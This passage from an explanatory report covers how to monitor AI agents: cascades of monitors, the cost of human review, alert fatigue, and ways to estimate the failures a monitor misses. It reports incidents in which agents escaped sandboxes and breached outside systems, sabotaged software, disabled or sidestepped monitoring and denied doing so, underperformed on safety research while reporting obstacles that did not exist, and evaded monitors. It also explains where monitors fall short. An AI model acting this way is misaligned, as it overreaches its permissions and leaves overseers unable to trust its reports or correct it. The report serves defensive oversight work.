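| Monitor, about 0.09% | 85.8% (no loss) | 960 | 1.9 hours |
| Monitor, about 0.09% | 50% | 960 | 3.2 hours |
| Monitor, about 0.09% | 20% | 960 | 8 hours |
| At random, without a monitor | – | 960 | 1,667 hours |

Even with a recall of 20%, the stricter threshold takes much less reviewer time per harmful run found than the original one, but this average leaves out the harmful runs that the monitor no longer catches. If recall is 50% at the stricter threshold, going back to the looser one would find 36 more harmful runs for about 23,100 more reviews, or 108 hours of reading for each additional run found. The operator should compare that time with the harm a missed run could cause.

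If a monitor's scores are coarse, there may be no threshold that keeps the number of flags within what the team can review. Suppose the monitor gives its top score to 60% of harmful runs but also to 0.5% of benign ones. Even its strictest threshold then produces about 5,060 flags a day. If the team picks 960 of them at random, it reads 19% of the flags and sees about 11 of the 100 harmful runs, so the system's recall is 11% even though the monitor's is 60%. Having a stronger monitor read the tied runs is a better way to choose among them.

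### Staged review

In staged review, a cheap monitor checks every run, a stronger one checks the runs the first flags, and people review the runs the stronger one also flags. In the invented deployment, suppose the cheap monitor flags 95% of harmful runs and 5% of benign ones. The stronger monitor flags 90% of the harmful runs it receives and 1.75% of the benign ones. Reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful runs that reach them.

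| Stage | Runs read | Harmful runs among them | Harmful runs flagged or recognised | Benign runs passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor | 1,000,000 | 100 | 95 | 49,995 |
| Stronger monitor | 50,090 | 95 | 85.5 | 875 |
| Reviewers | 960 | 85.5 | 68.4 | – |

The whole system has a recall of 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.68, which is lower than any single stage's. In return, the stronger monitor reads 95% fewer runs than it would without the cheap one. Reviewers read 960 runs a day instead of 50,090, which cuts their daily work from about 8,350 hours to 160.

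The multiplication is correct only if each figure is a conditional recall, the share of harmful runs reaching a stage that the stage catches. Multiplying recalls measured separately on a common test set can give a different answer. Suppose the cheap monitor alone misses five of 100 harmful runs and the stronger one alone misses ten. Together, the two stages catch 90 if the cheap monitor's five misses are among the stronger one's ten, but only 85 if they miss entirely different runs.

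When either monitor can alert a reviewer, it helps if the two miss different failures, because one can catch what the other misses. But if both must flag a run before anyone reviews it, missing different failures makes the system worse, because reviewers won't see a failure that either monitor misses.

Testers must also measure the stronger monitor's false positive rate on the runs that the cheap monitor flags. The benign runs among these look more suspicious than average, so a rate measured on ordinary traffic would probably be too low.

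The later stages help little if the cheap monitor misses most runs with a new type of failure. If a probe used as the cheap monitor catches only 10% of these runs, the whole system will find at most 10% of them, even if the stronger monitor would have recognised every one. In the example, with the other two stages unchanged, it would find 7%. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), a paper on workflows where language models pass work to one another, describes the same limit in its own design, since errors that the screening model misses never reach the reviewing model. A withheld-type test is therefore most important for the stage that reads everything.

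The paper also gives a condition for when screening saves money. Let *c*₁ be the cost of one reading by the cheap monitor, *c*₂ the cost of one by the stronger monitor, and ρ the share of runs passed on. The average cost per run is *c*₁ + ρ*c*₂, so screening costs less than having the stronger monitor read everything when

*c*₁ < (1 − ρ)*c*₂.

If a cheap monitor passes 5% of runs on to a stronger one, using both costs less than running the stronger monitor on every run, as long as the cheap monitor costs less than 95% as much per run. If it costs a hundredth as much, using both costs about 6% as much as using the stronger monitor alone.

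### Published costs of two cascades

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements for a staged system at Anthropic that screens conversations with a chat assistant and blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A flag from the last stage leads to a refusal, so no person has to read it.

In the two-stage version, the first classifier reads all traffic, costs about a third as much to run as the second, and passes on about 10% of what it reads. By the formula above, the first stage should account for 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.10), or 77%, of the total cost, which matches the share the researchers report. In the production version, they replaced the first classifier with a probe that costs almost nothing to run and passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

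| System | Computing cost relative to the older system | Refusals on production traffic | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Single classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage version | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Production version | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The two-stage version costs 5.4 times less than the single classifier, but not all of the saving comes from staging. A newer, better-optimised second-stage model accounts for a factor of three, leaving a factor of about 1.8 for everything else, including staging.

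The figures in the last column are also imprecise. Testers found two serious vulnerabilities in the single classifier, five in the two-stage version and one in the production version, so chance could explain the differences. These results support the claim that the cheaper systems were not obviously weaker, but they don't measure recall, because the testers were searching for weaknesses and did not sample harmful conversations from real traffic.

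The refusal rate is easier to use for estimating workload. At 0.05%, a million conversations would produce 500 flags. Reading each one for ten minutes would take 83 hours, or about ten reviewers working for a day. Agent runs can be much longer and more ambiguous than chats, so an operator shouldn't expect the same rate from a monitor for agents.

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with two thresholds. Their probe clears prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and passes the rest to a Gemini model. The cascade's recall is the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags, plus the share it passes on multiplied by the Gemini model's recall on those. The cascade had a lower error than running Gemini 2.5 Flash on every prompt, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending 8% of the prompts to Flash also gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. However, the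 error bars overlapped at most settings, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

"Error" here is a weighted average in which a percentage point on the false positive rate for ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a point on the miss rate. This weighting still treats a miss as worse than a false alarm when harmful prompts are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a point on the false positive rate represents about 10,000 times as many prompts as a point on the miss rate, so one miss counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. Operators who use such a score to choose a cascade should redo this calculation with their own base rate.

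### How fast and how accurately people review

Ten minutes per review may be optimistic. According to Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage*, human annotators in a 2025 study averaged 103 minutes per transcript and reached an AUROC of only 0.65. At that speed, twenty reviewers would read 93 transcripts a day. Reviewing the 960 flags from the staged example in a day would take 206 people.

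*Think Fast* (2026) reuses these reviews to estimate how long monitoring tasks take. Annotators reported times of 20 to 356 minutes for the 153 reviews, with a geometric mean of 81 minutes, which the paper uses as an estimate of the median. Operators should plan staffing with the ordinary mean, because a few very long reviews take up a large part of the total time. If they used 81 minutes in the formula, they would hire about a fifth too few people.

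The annotators had coding backgrounds and basic training but no extensive calibration. They received a flat fee per transcript, which may have encouraged some to hurry. They also had to judge each transcript from scratch. A reviewer who starts with the monitor's explanation and the exact step that triggered the flag should be faster, although a convincing but wrong explanation could mislead them.

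The annotators' accuracy matters as much as their time. If their scores for harmful and benign runs followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.65 would mean that they recognised about 38% of harmful runs while wrongly flagging 20% of benign ones. On the same assumptions, the best AI monitor in the study, with an AUROC of 0.87, would recognise about 77% of harmful runs. If reviewers in the staged example recognised 38% of the harmful runs they read, the system's recall would fall from 68% to 32%.

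This rough calculation is based on one group of lightly trained annotators, but it casts doubt on the habit of treating the reviewer's verdict as the truth. An operator can measure *v* directly by giving reviewers transcripts with known labels.

Two people could read each flagged transcript. If each recognised 80% of harmful runs and their errors were independent, 96% of harmful runs would be recognised by at least one reader. As with monitors, their errors are probably correlated, so the gain would be smaller. Double reading also halves the number of flags the team can handle. In the invented deployment, twenty reviewers could then read 480 flags a day, and the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.04%.

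Choosing what people review may help more than spreading their attention over everything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison in which targeted escalation had a true positive rate about 15% better than blanket oversight, at a false positive rate of 1%. The comparison measured this gain at only one threshold, and the book warns against assuming that it holds at others.

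### Alert fatigue

Reviewers may also become less careful as false alarms accumulate. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted on the blog thezvi, said people get tired of reading fake or minor issues and stop looking. That is an anecdote, but researchers have measured similar effects among doctors and nurses who receive software warnings about drug interactions or overdue tests.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) uses records from 112 clinicians, covering about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. A clinician's likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per patient visit, and by another 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Two extra reminders per visit and a ten-point rise in repeats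 would together cut acceptance to about 40% of its original level.

Other results from the same study complicate the usual account of fatigue. Acceptance did not depend on how many patients a clinician saw, and acceptance of newly launched reminders did not decline over time. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders. Ancker and colleagues also cite a review of earlier studies that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the percentage overridden.

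The study did not assign clinicians different numbers of alerts, so differences in their patients or clinics could explain part of the association. Nobody checked which of the million or more alerts deserved a response. A clinician who ignores a useless reminder has made the right decision, so a lower acceptance rate isn't the same as lower recall. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports a similar limitation in a study of British nurses. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them and reported being less vigilant than those who received fewer than ten, but the study was cross-sectional and relied partly on self-reports.

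Total alert volume may affect transcript reviewers less than clinicians, because medical alerts interrupt clinicians who are busy with patients, whereas reading flags may be a reviewer's main job. The finding about repeats seems more likely to carry over, because a monitor will often flag the same harmless agent behaviour repeatedly. Operators can group such flags so that a reviewer judges the pattern once. They should still sample from the groups, since a harmful run could resemble behaviour that reviewers have already dismissed.

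### Rare harm is easier to overlook

When nearly every transcript is benign, reviewers also face what psychologists call the low-prevalence effect, in which people are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of targets that participants missed was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of trials as when they appeared in 50%.

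In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session, where half had cancer. Experts missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal screening than in the single session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* puts radiologists' miss rates for rare targets at up to 30%.

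Precision therefore matters more than the review-load formula suggests, because it determines how often reviewers see a harmful run. With Kimi K3's rates in the invented deployment, one flagged run in 281 would be harmful. After two stages of automatic screening, it would be one in 11. The extra screening saves reading time and may also raise the share of harmful runs that reviewers recognise. One in 11 is still rare by the standards of these experiments, in which untrained people missed at least 40% of targets when these appeared in a tenth of trials or fewer.

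The size of the effect probably won't carry over to transcript review, because a visual search is a quick look at an image, whereas a transcript takes minutes to read and often requires judging whether an action was permitted. Even in medicine, the effect doesn't always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rarer targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

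*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as particularly stubborn. Of seven remedies tried in one set, including forcing people to slow down and having them work in pairs, only one increased detection. It gave participants bursts of trials in which targets were common, with feedback on their answers. It also increased false alarms. An operator could try the same with short practice sessions on known harmful transcripts. Scattering known positives through the normal workload is less promising as a remedy, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case.

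### Computing cost and delay

Monitors also use computing power. Kramár and colleagues note that having a comparably capable language model read every interaction could double the cost of running the original model. A staged system should cost much less. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring would use roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

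OpenAI's system starts with probes that run on every token the agent generates. They pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which use progressively more compute and examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. If the probes use almost no compute, the overhead is roughly the share of activity they pass on multiplied by how much compute it takes to investigate that activity relative to generating it. An overhead of 20% could mean investigating a fifth of all activity with as much compute as the agent used, or 2% with ten times as much. OpenAI gives only the total, so outsiders can't tell whether a stricter first stage would save much compute.

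Anthropic's production version probably has a lower overhead. An earlier paper reported a 23% overhead for the previous generation. If the older system in the table above had about the same overhead, the production version would add less than 1%. The comparison doesn't show that OpenAI's overhead is too high, because Anthropic's version screens chat for a narrow set of dangerous topics, while OpenAI's investigators look for many kinds of misconduct in long agent runs.

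Every stage also adds delay, and people add the most. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. The damage in the PyPI incident took less than an hour, so even a response that met both targets might have come too late to prevent all of it.

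A deadline like this requires more reviewers than it would take to handle the average daily load. In the invented deployment, 960 flags a day is 40 an hour. Twenty people spread over three shifts could read 40 an hour, so they would keep up only if the flags arrived at a steady rate. False alarms tend to come in bursts, for example when a customer starts a new kind of project. If 240 extra flags arrived one day, the team would fall behind by a quarter of a day and have no spare time to catch up. The operator would need more staff, a lower false positive rate, or a rule for reading the most serious flags first.

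A short deadline also makes false alarms more disruptive. A reviewer who needs 103 minutes for a transcript can't clear it in 30, so under OpenAI's rule the teams would pause harmless work whenever the evidence took that long to read. For these alerts, *R* in the expected-cost rule should include the time of everyone paged and the delay to the interrupted work, which justifies a higher threshold than for flags that wait in an ordinary queue.

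## Estimating missed failures after deployment

When reviewers read the flagged runs, the operator learns the monitor's precision in deployment but not its recall. Suppose the monitor flags 960 of a million runs, and reviewers confirm that 50 of these are harmful. Precision is then 5.2%, but recall also depends on the 999,040 unflagged runs, which the reviewers haven't read. Recall is 100% if none of those runs are harmful, 50% if 50 are, and 1% if 4,950 are.

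Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. Patients who test positive usually get a definitive test, such as a biopsy, while most who test negative don't. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients test positive, and biopsies of all 100 find disease in 40. Doctors also biopsy 90 of the 900 patients who tested negative and find disease in two. Among patients who had a biopsy, the screening test caught 40 of 42 cases, a recall of 95%. But if the doctors chose those 90 at random, each represents ten patients, so the test probably missed about 20 cases and its recall is about 67%.

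### Reading a sample of unflagged runs

An operator can make the same correction by having reviewers read a random sample of unflagged runs, but this takes a lot of reviewing when harm is rare. If 50 of the 999,040 unflagged runs are harmful (about one in 20,000), a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them 95% of the time. Even if reviewers found no harm in a sample of that size, up to about 3,000 unflagged runs could still be harmful, so recall could be anywhere from under 2% to 100%.

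Reviewers would have to read about 60,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding even one missed failure. At ten minutes each, that is 10,000 hours, or about 62 working days for a team of twenty. They would have to read about 242,000 runs to estimate the 50 misses with a standard error of 12.5, which would put recall between 40% and 66%.

Reviewers' errors also matter more in such a sample. If they mistake one benign run in 1,000 for a harmful one, they will report about 20 benign runs as harmful for every truly harmful run they report, so a second person should check each reported run. If they recognise only 80% of the harmful runs they read, the operator should divide the estimated number of misses by 0.8.

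Sampling more heavily from runs that scored just below the threshold makes the work more productive. To keep the estimate unbiased, the operator gives each discovery a weight. If *q*ᵢ is the probability that run *i* entered the sample, then

estimated misses = Σ 1/*q*ᵢ,

where the sum covers the harmful runs that reviewers found. The table shows how this might work with 2,000 reviews.

| Monitor's score | Unflagged runs | Harmful among them | Runs reviewed | Expected discoveries | Weight of each discovery |
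|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 5,000 | 30 | 1,000 | 6 | 5 |
| Middle | 94,040 | 15 | 500 | 0.08 | 188 |
| Low | 900,000 | 5 | 500 | 0.003 | 1,800 |

Reviewers would find about six missed failures, compared with an average of 0.1 if they read 2,000 runs chosen at random. This method is a good way to collect new training examples, but it still gives a poor estimate of recall. In 92% of such samples, reviewers would find no missed failures in the lower two bands. They would then typically estimate 30 misses and a recall of 63%, when the true figures are 50 misses and 50%. Very occasionally they would find a missed failure in the lowest band, which would count as 1,800 misses and reduce the estimated recall to about 3%.

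With the best division of reviews among the bands, reviewers would need to read about 67,000 runs instead of 242,000 to reach the same standard error of 12.5. They would read every run just below the threshold and spend most of the remaining reviews on the lowest band, because it contains so many runs. An operator can't skip that band, since a monitor may give a new failure type the same low scores as ordinary work.

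A stronger monitor can do most of this reading. In OpenAI's staged system, probes screen activity first. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company sends a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag to a language-model reviewer, because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that the company's most advanced training runs and its internal coding traffic go straight to that reviewer.

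In the earlier example of staged review, the first monitor left about 950,000 runs unflagged each day. Sending a 5% sample of these to the stronger monitor would add 47,500 runs a day, nearly doubling its work. If the first monitor never caught some failure type that occurred 100 times a day, about five of those runs would enter the daily sample. A stronger monitor with 90% recall on that type would catch one almost immediately. If the type occurred once a day, the first catch would take 22 days on average. A failure that both monitors miss would stay hidden until people read some of the runs that the stronger monitor had cleared.

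### Rerunning the monitor on past incidents

Known failures take less work to collect from past incidents, because someone has already found and labelled them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test based on incidents from the limited internal use of a model trained to work alone for long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. In one run, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its results to a public code repository, although it had been told to post them only to Slack. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops and can pause the session.

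OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model again under the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. It gave no counts, so outsiders can't calculate recall.

The severity ratings are debatable too. In one miss, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out. In another, it logged in to other machines assigned to its user and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees, without a good reason. A reviewer who judged attempts rather than outcomes might have rated both as more severe.

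Rerunning the agent also makes the comparison less exact because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the agent may not repeat the same misaligned action. Testers can instead run the new monitor on the saved transcripts, as Anthropic did with its cybersecurity incidents. This keeps the harmful actions fixed, but testers can't see how the agent would have responded if the monitor had intervened.

OpenAI later also replayed the Hugging Face attack. The current monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their restricted environment, and more than 30 hours before the point where they had breached Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in response to that attack, so the replay was not a held-out test. Diario TI adds that nobody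 has published an independent validation of the replay, and that OpenAI's misalignment monitors weren't running in the original evaluations. At least part of the improvement therefore comes from switching monitors on.

Past incidents include only failures that somebody noticed, as do the 52 dangerous actions in the Claude Code test. Suppose there are 100 obvious failures and 100 subtle ones, and people have found 90 of the obvious ones and five of the subtle ones. A new monitor that catches 95% of obvious failures and 20% of subtle ones would have a recall of 91% on the 95 known failures, but 57.5% on all 200.

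OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), objects that this is weak evidence of high recall if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Past incidents are still useful as a minimum standard, since a monitor that misses failures people have already found needs more work.

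### Finding failures without the monitor

Operators can also look for failures using information that the monitor doesn't use. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had language models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened. The models weren't given a list of failure types. They judged whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong that might explain the change, then grouped the problems they found into themes.

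In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, but the request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and complained that all the data had gone. A monitor that read only the request and the code could easily have missed it.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. Worsening mood is a useful starting point, but a weak signal for estimating recall. If mood worsened in 10% of conversations, and violations were twice as common there as in the rest, those conversations would contain only 18% of all violations. The method also requires a user who reacts, so it would not work for an agent running overnight with no user present. In one conversation, ChatGPT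 had helped write what may have been a romance scam, and the search found it only because the user's own messages expressed distress. Sheahan calls this discovery fortunate.

Staff who work closely with an agent may notice failures that monitors miss. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of one such case. When researchers gave GPT-6 Astra safety research tasks, they saw it abandon working solutions and report obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

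OpenAI then compared matched coding tasks whose prompts described them as either safety research or capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. Any single poor result could be an ordinary mistake, so a monitor reading one transcript at a time might never detect this failure. Comparing groups of runs reveals it, and nobody has to decide which individual runs are harmful. The comparison can't establish a motive, though, and an OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic.

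*Incident Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026, describes a cybersecurity challenge in which AISI gave agents open internet access. AISI had no monitor built to watch the agents during the evaluation. The first sign of trouble was in network records, where its general security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff soon found a run in which an agent had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

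AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the challenge using automated scanning and expert manual analysis. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5, and the other used GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI did not state in its announcement how many runs its experts read in full, so the count could exclude actions the automated scan missed.

Reviewing every run removes the sampling problem and is feasible for a small batch. Reading 122 transcripts would take about 210 hours at 103 minutes each, the average in the annotator study described earlier. But AISI chose this batch because something had already gone wrong in it, so its share of runs with unsanctioned actions is a poor estimate of the share in other evaluations. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

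### Estimating the total from two monitors

When two monitors check the same runs, the overlap between the failures they catch gives an estimate of how many both missed. This method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. Biologists catch, mark and release some fish, then catch another batch. If 60% of the new batch are marked, the first batch probably contained about 60% of the fish in the lake.

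For monitors, let *a* be the number of confirmed failures that monitor A flags, *b* the number that monitor B flags, and *m* the number that both flag. If the two monitors' misses are independent, *m*/*b* estimates A's recall, and the total number of failures is about

*N* = *ab*/*m*.

Suppose monitor A flags 60 failures, monitor B flags 50, and 30 of these are flagged by both. A caught 30 of B's 50, so its recall is about 60% and the total number of failures is about 100. Together the monitors have found 80, so about 20 remain undetected. Reviewers have to check every flag from both monitors, but they don't have to read any unflagged runs. The overlap needs to be reasonably large, because with small counts a difference of one failure changes the estimate substantially. With counts of 6, 5 and 3, the estimated total is 10, but it would be 15 if the overlap were 2 and 7.5 if it were 4.

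The method can greatly overestimate recall when both monitors miss the same type of failure. Suppose there are 300 failures, 200 of them of a type that neither monitor ever flags, and the monitors produce the counts above on the other 100. The operator could not detect the problem from the counts, and would still estimate a total of 100 failures and a recall of 60% for A, when its true recall is 20%.

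A milder version occurs whenever some failures are harder for both monitors to catch. Suppose that each monitor catches 90% of 100 easy failures and 10% of 100 hard ones, independently within each group. Each then flags 100 failures and the overlap is 82, so the estimated total is 122 instead of 200. The estimated recall is 82%, but the true recall is 50%. In large samples, if *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the monitors' recalls and *C* is the covariance of their chances of catching a failure,

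estimated total / true total = *r*₁*r*₂ / (*r*₁*r*₂ + *C*).

The estimate is too low if the monitors tend to catch the same failures (*C* is positive) and too high if they tend to catch different ones (*C* is negative). Two language-model monitors probably have similar weaknesses, so operators should treat the result as a rough minimum for the number of failures. Pairing a monitor with network logs or customer complaints should reduce the underestimate, although conspicuous failures are easier to find in any of these ways.

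### Sending test cases through the live pipeline

With random sampling and capture-recapture, the operator doesn't know in advance which runs are harmful. Testers can instead insert transcripts they know are harmful into the live pipeline and record what happens to each one. For example, they might insert 200 transcripts, of which the monitor flags 180, an automatic filter passes 120 of those to reviewers, and the reviewers escalate 90. The monitor's recall on these transcripts is 90%, but the whole system's is 45%, with a 95% interval of 38% to 52%.

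Testers should count a case as caught only if it reaches a person who recognises it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* describes an incident at OpenAI on 3 October 2026 in which an agent instructed not to send Slack messages decided that the instruction also applied to safety alerts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* adds that the monitor kept recording its findings but nobody received an alert. A test that checked only whether the monitor flagged the inserted cases would have missed this failure.

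Reviewers should not know which cases are tests, but someone else must keep a list of them so that the company doesn't respond to an invented emergency or count the tests as real incidents. Testers should also start some cases as actual agent runs in each kind of workload, with harmless stand-ins for the damage. If they only place finished transcripts in the monitor's queue, they don't test whether real runs from that workload reach it.

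Recall measured on inserted failures applies only to failures that resemble them, and testers can insert only what they have thought of or found. Automated searches can widen that range. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that change a model's tasks and surroundings, observe what it does, and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI can then test whether its safeguards would detect such behaviour. Some of these failures may be too rare to appear in ordinary traffic, so adding them makes a better test than using past incidents alone. But the auditors have to recognise a failure before anyone can add it to a test, and they could miss the same kinds of failure as the monitor.

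### What companies publish

GovAI concluded that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of Anthropic's or OpenAI's offline monitoring from what they publish. It knew of no other companies that had published anything about their offline monitoring. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks pass later filters and reach human review. In the example with 200 inserted cases, that would mean publishing the 90% flagged but not the 45% that reached human review.

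GovAI recommends that companies

1. report the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review;
3. report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they represent.

OpenAI has since published more about coverage and delay. The Tribune reports that OpenAI monitors every reinforcement-learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, all internal coding traffic, and most workloads of models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. This partly meets GovAI's request for coverage by deployment type, but "most" could mean anything from 51% to 99%.

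OpenAI has also given times for an escape on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. The monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, and Diario TI reports that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The training run stopped about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, so fast detection doesn't guarantee a quick end to the activity. Average detection times also leave out undetected attacks, which is a form of verification bias.

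Recall through the whole pipeline would be more informative, but the highlights of OpenAI's latest system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, don't include it. They cover the models' capabilities and their behaviour in alignment tests.

Companies also publish the number of flags a model receives, which depends on the monitor's recall and precision as well as on how often the model misbehaves. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If few of the flags were false alarms and the monitor had the same recall for both models, Astra misbehaved about half as often. But if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, the two models misbehaved about equally often.

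Recall may not stay constant between models. GPT-6 Astra's underperformance on safety research did not appear in Sol, and the monitors did not flag it. According to the GPT-6.2 highlights, in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A fall in flags is therefore much stronger evidence of better behaviour if the developer also inserts test cases from the new model and finds that recall has not fallen.

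### Runs the monitor never receives

All these estimates can leave out runs that never reach a monitor. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that, in several cases, an agent had launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. Help Net Security reports that the agent itself was still monitored. In a related incident, an agent copying existing code removed the monitor from the system it was building, then denied it when the user asked.

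If *c* is the share of harmful runs that reach the monitor, and *r* is the monitor's recall on those,

recall over all runs = *c* × *r*.

The share of all runs that reach the monitor can be a poor substitute for *c*, the share of harmful runs that reach it. A company might monitor 95% of its runs, but if the other 5% contain 30% of the harmful runs, a monitor with a recall of 80% would catch only 56% of all harmful runs. Unmonitored runs could plausibly be more dangerous than average if agents that ignore other restrictions are also more likely to launch work without a monitor.

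If the operator samples unflagged runs from the monitor's own records, the sample will leave out any runs the monitor never read. To find these, the operator needs an independent list of runs, for example from the servers that run the model. Comparing how much text the model generated in each workload with how much the monitor read would show where runs are missing, without anyone having to judge a transcript. Reviewers could then read a sample of the missing runs to see whether they contain more harm than the monitored ones.

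OpenAI has instructed the automatic reviewer for its internal coding agents to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a monitoring safety case (a documented argument that monitoring is adequate) for every category of workload, and to automatically shut down any workload that falls short. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it monitors its frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.
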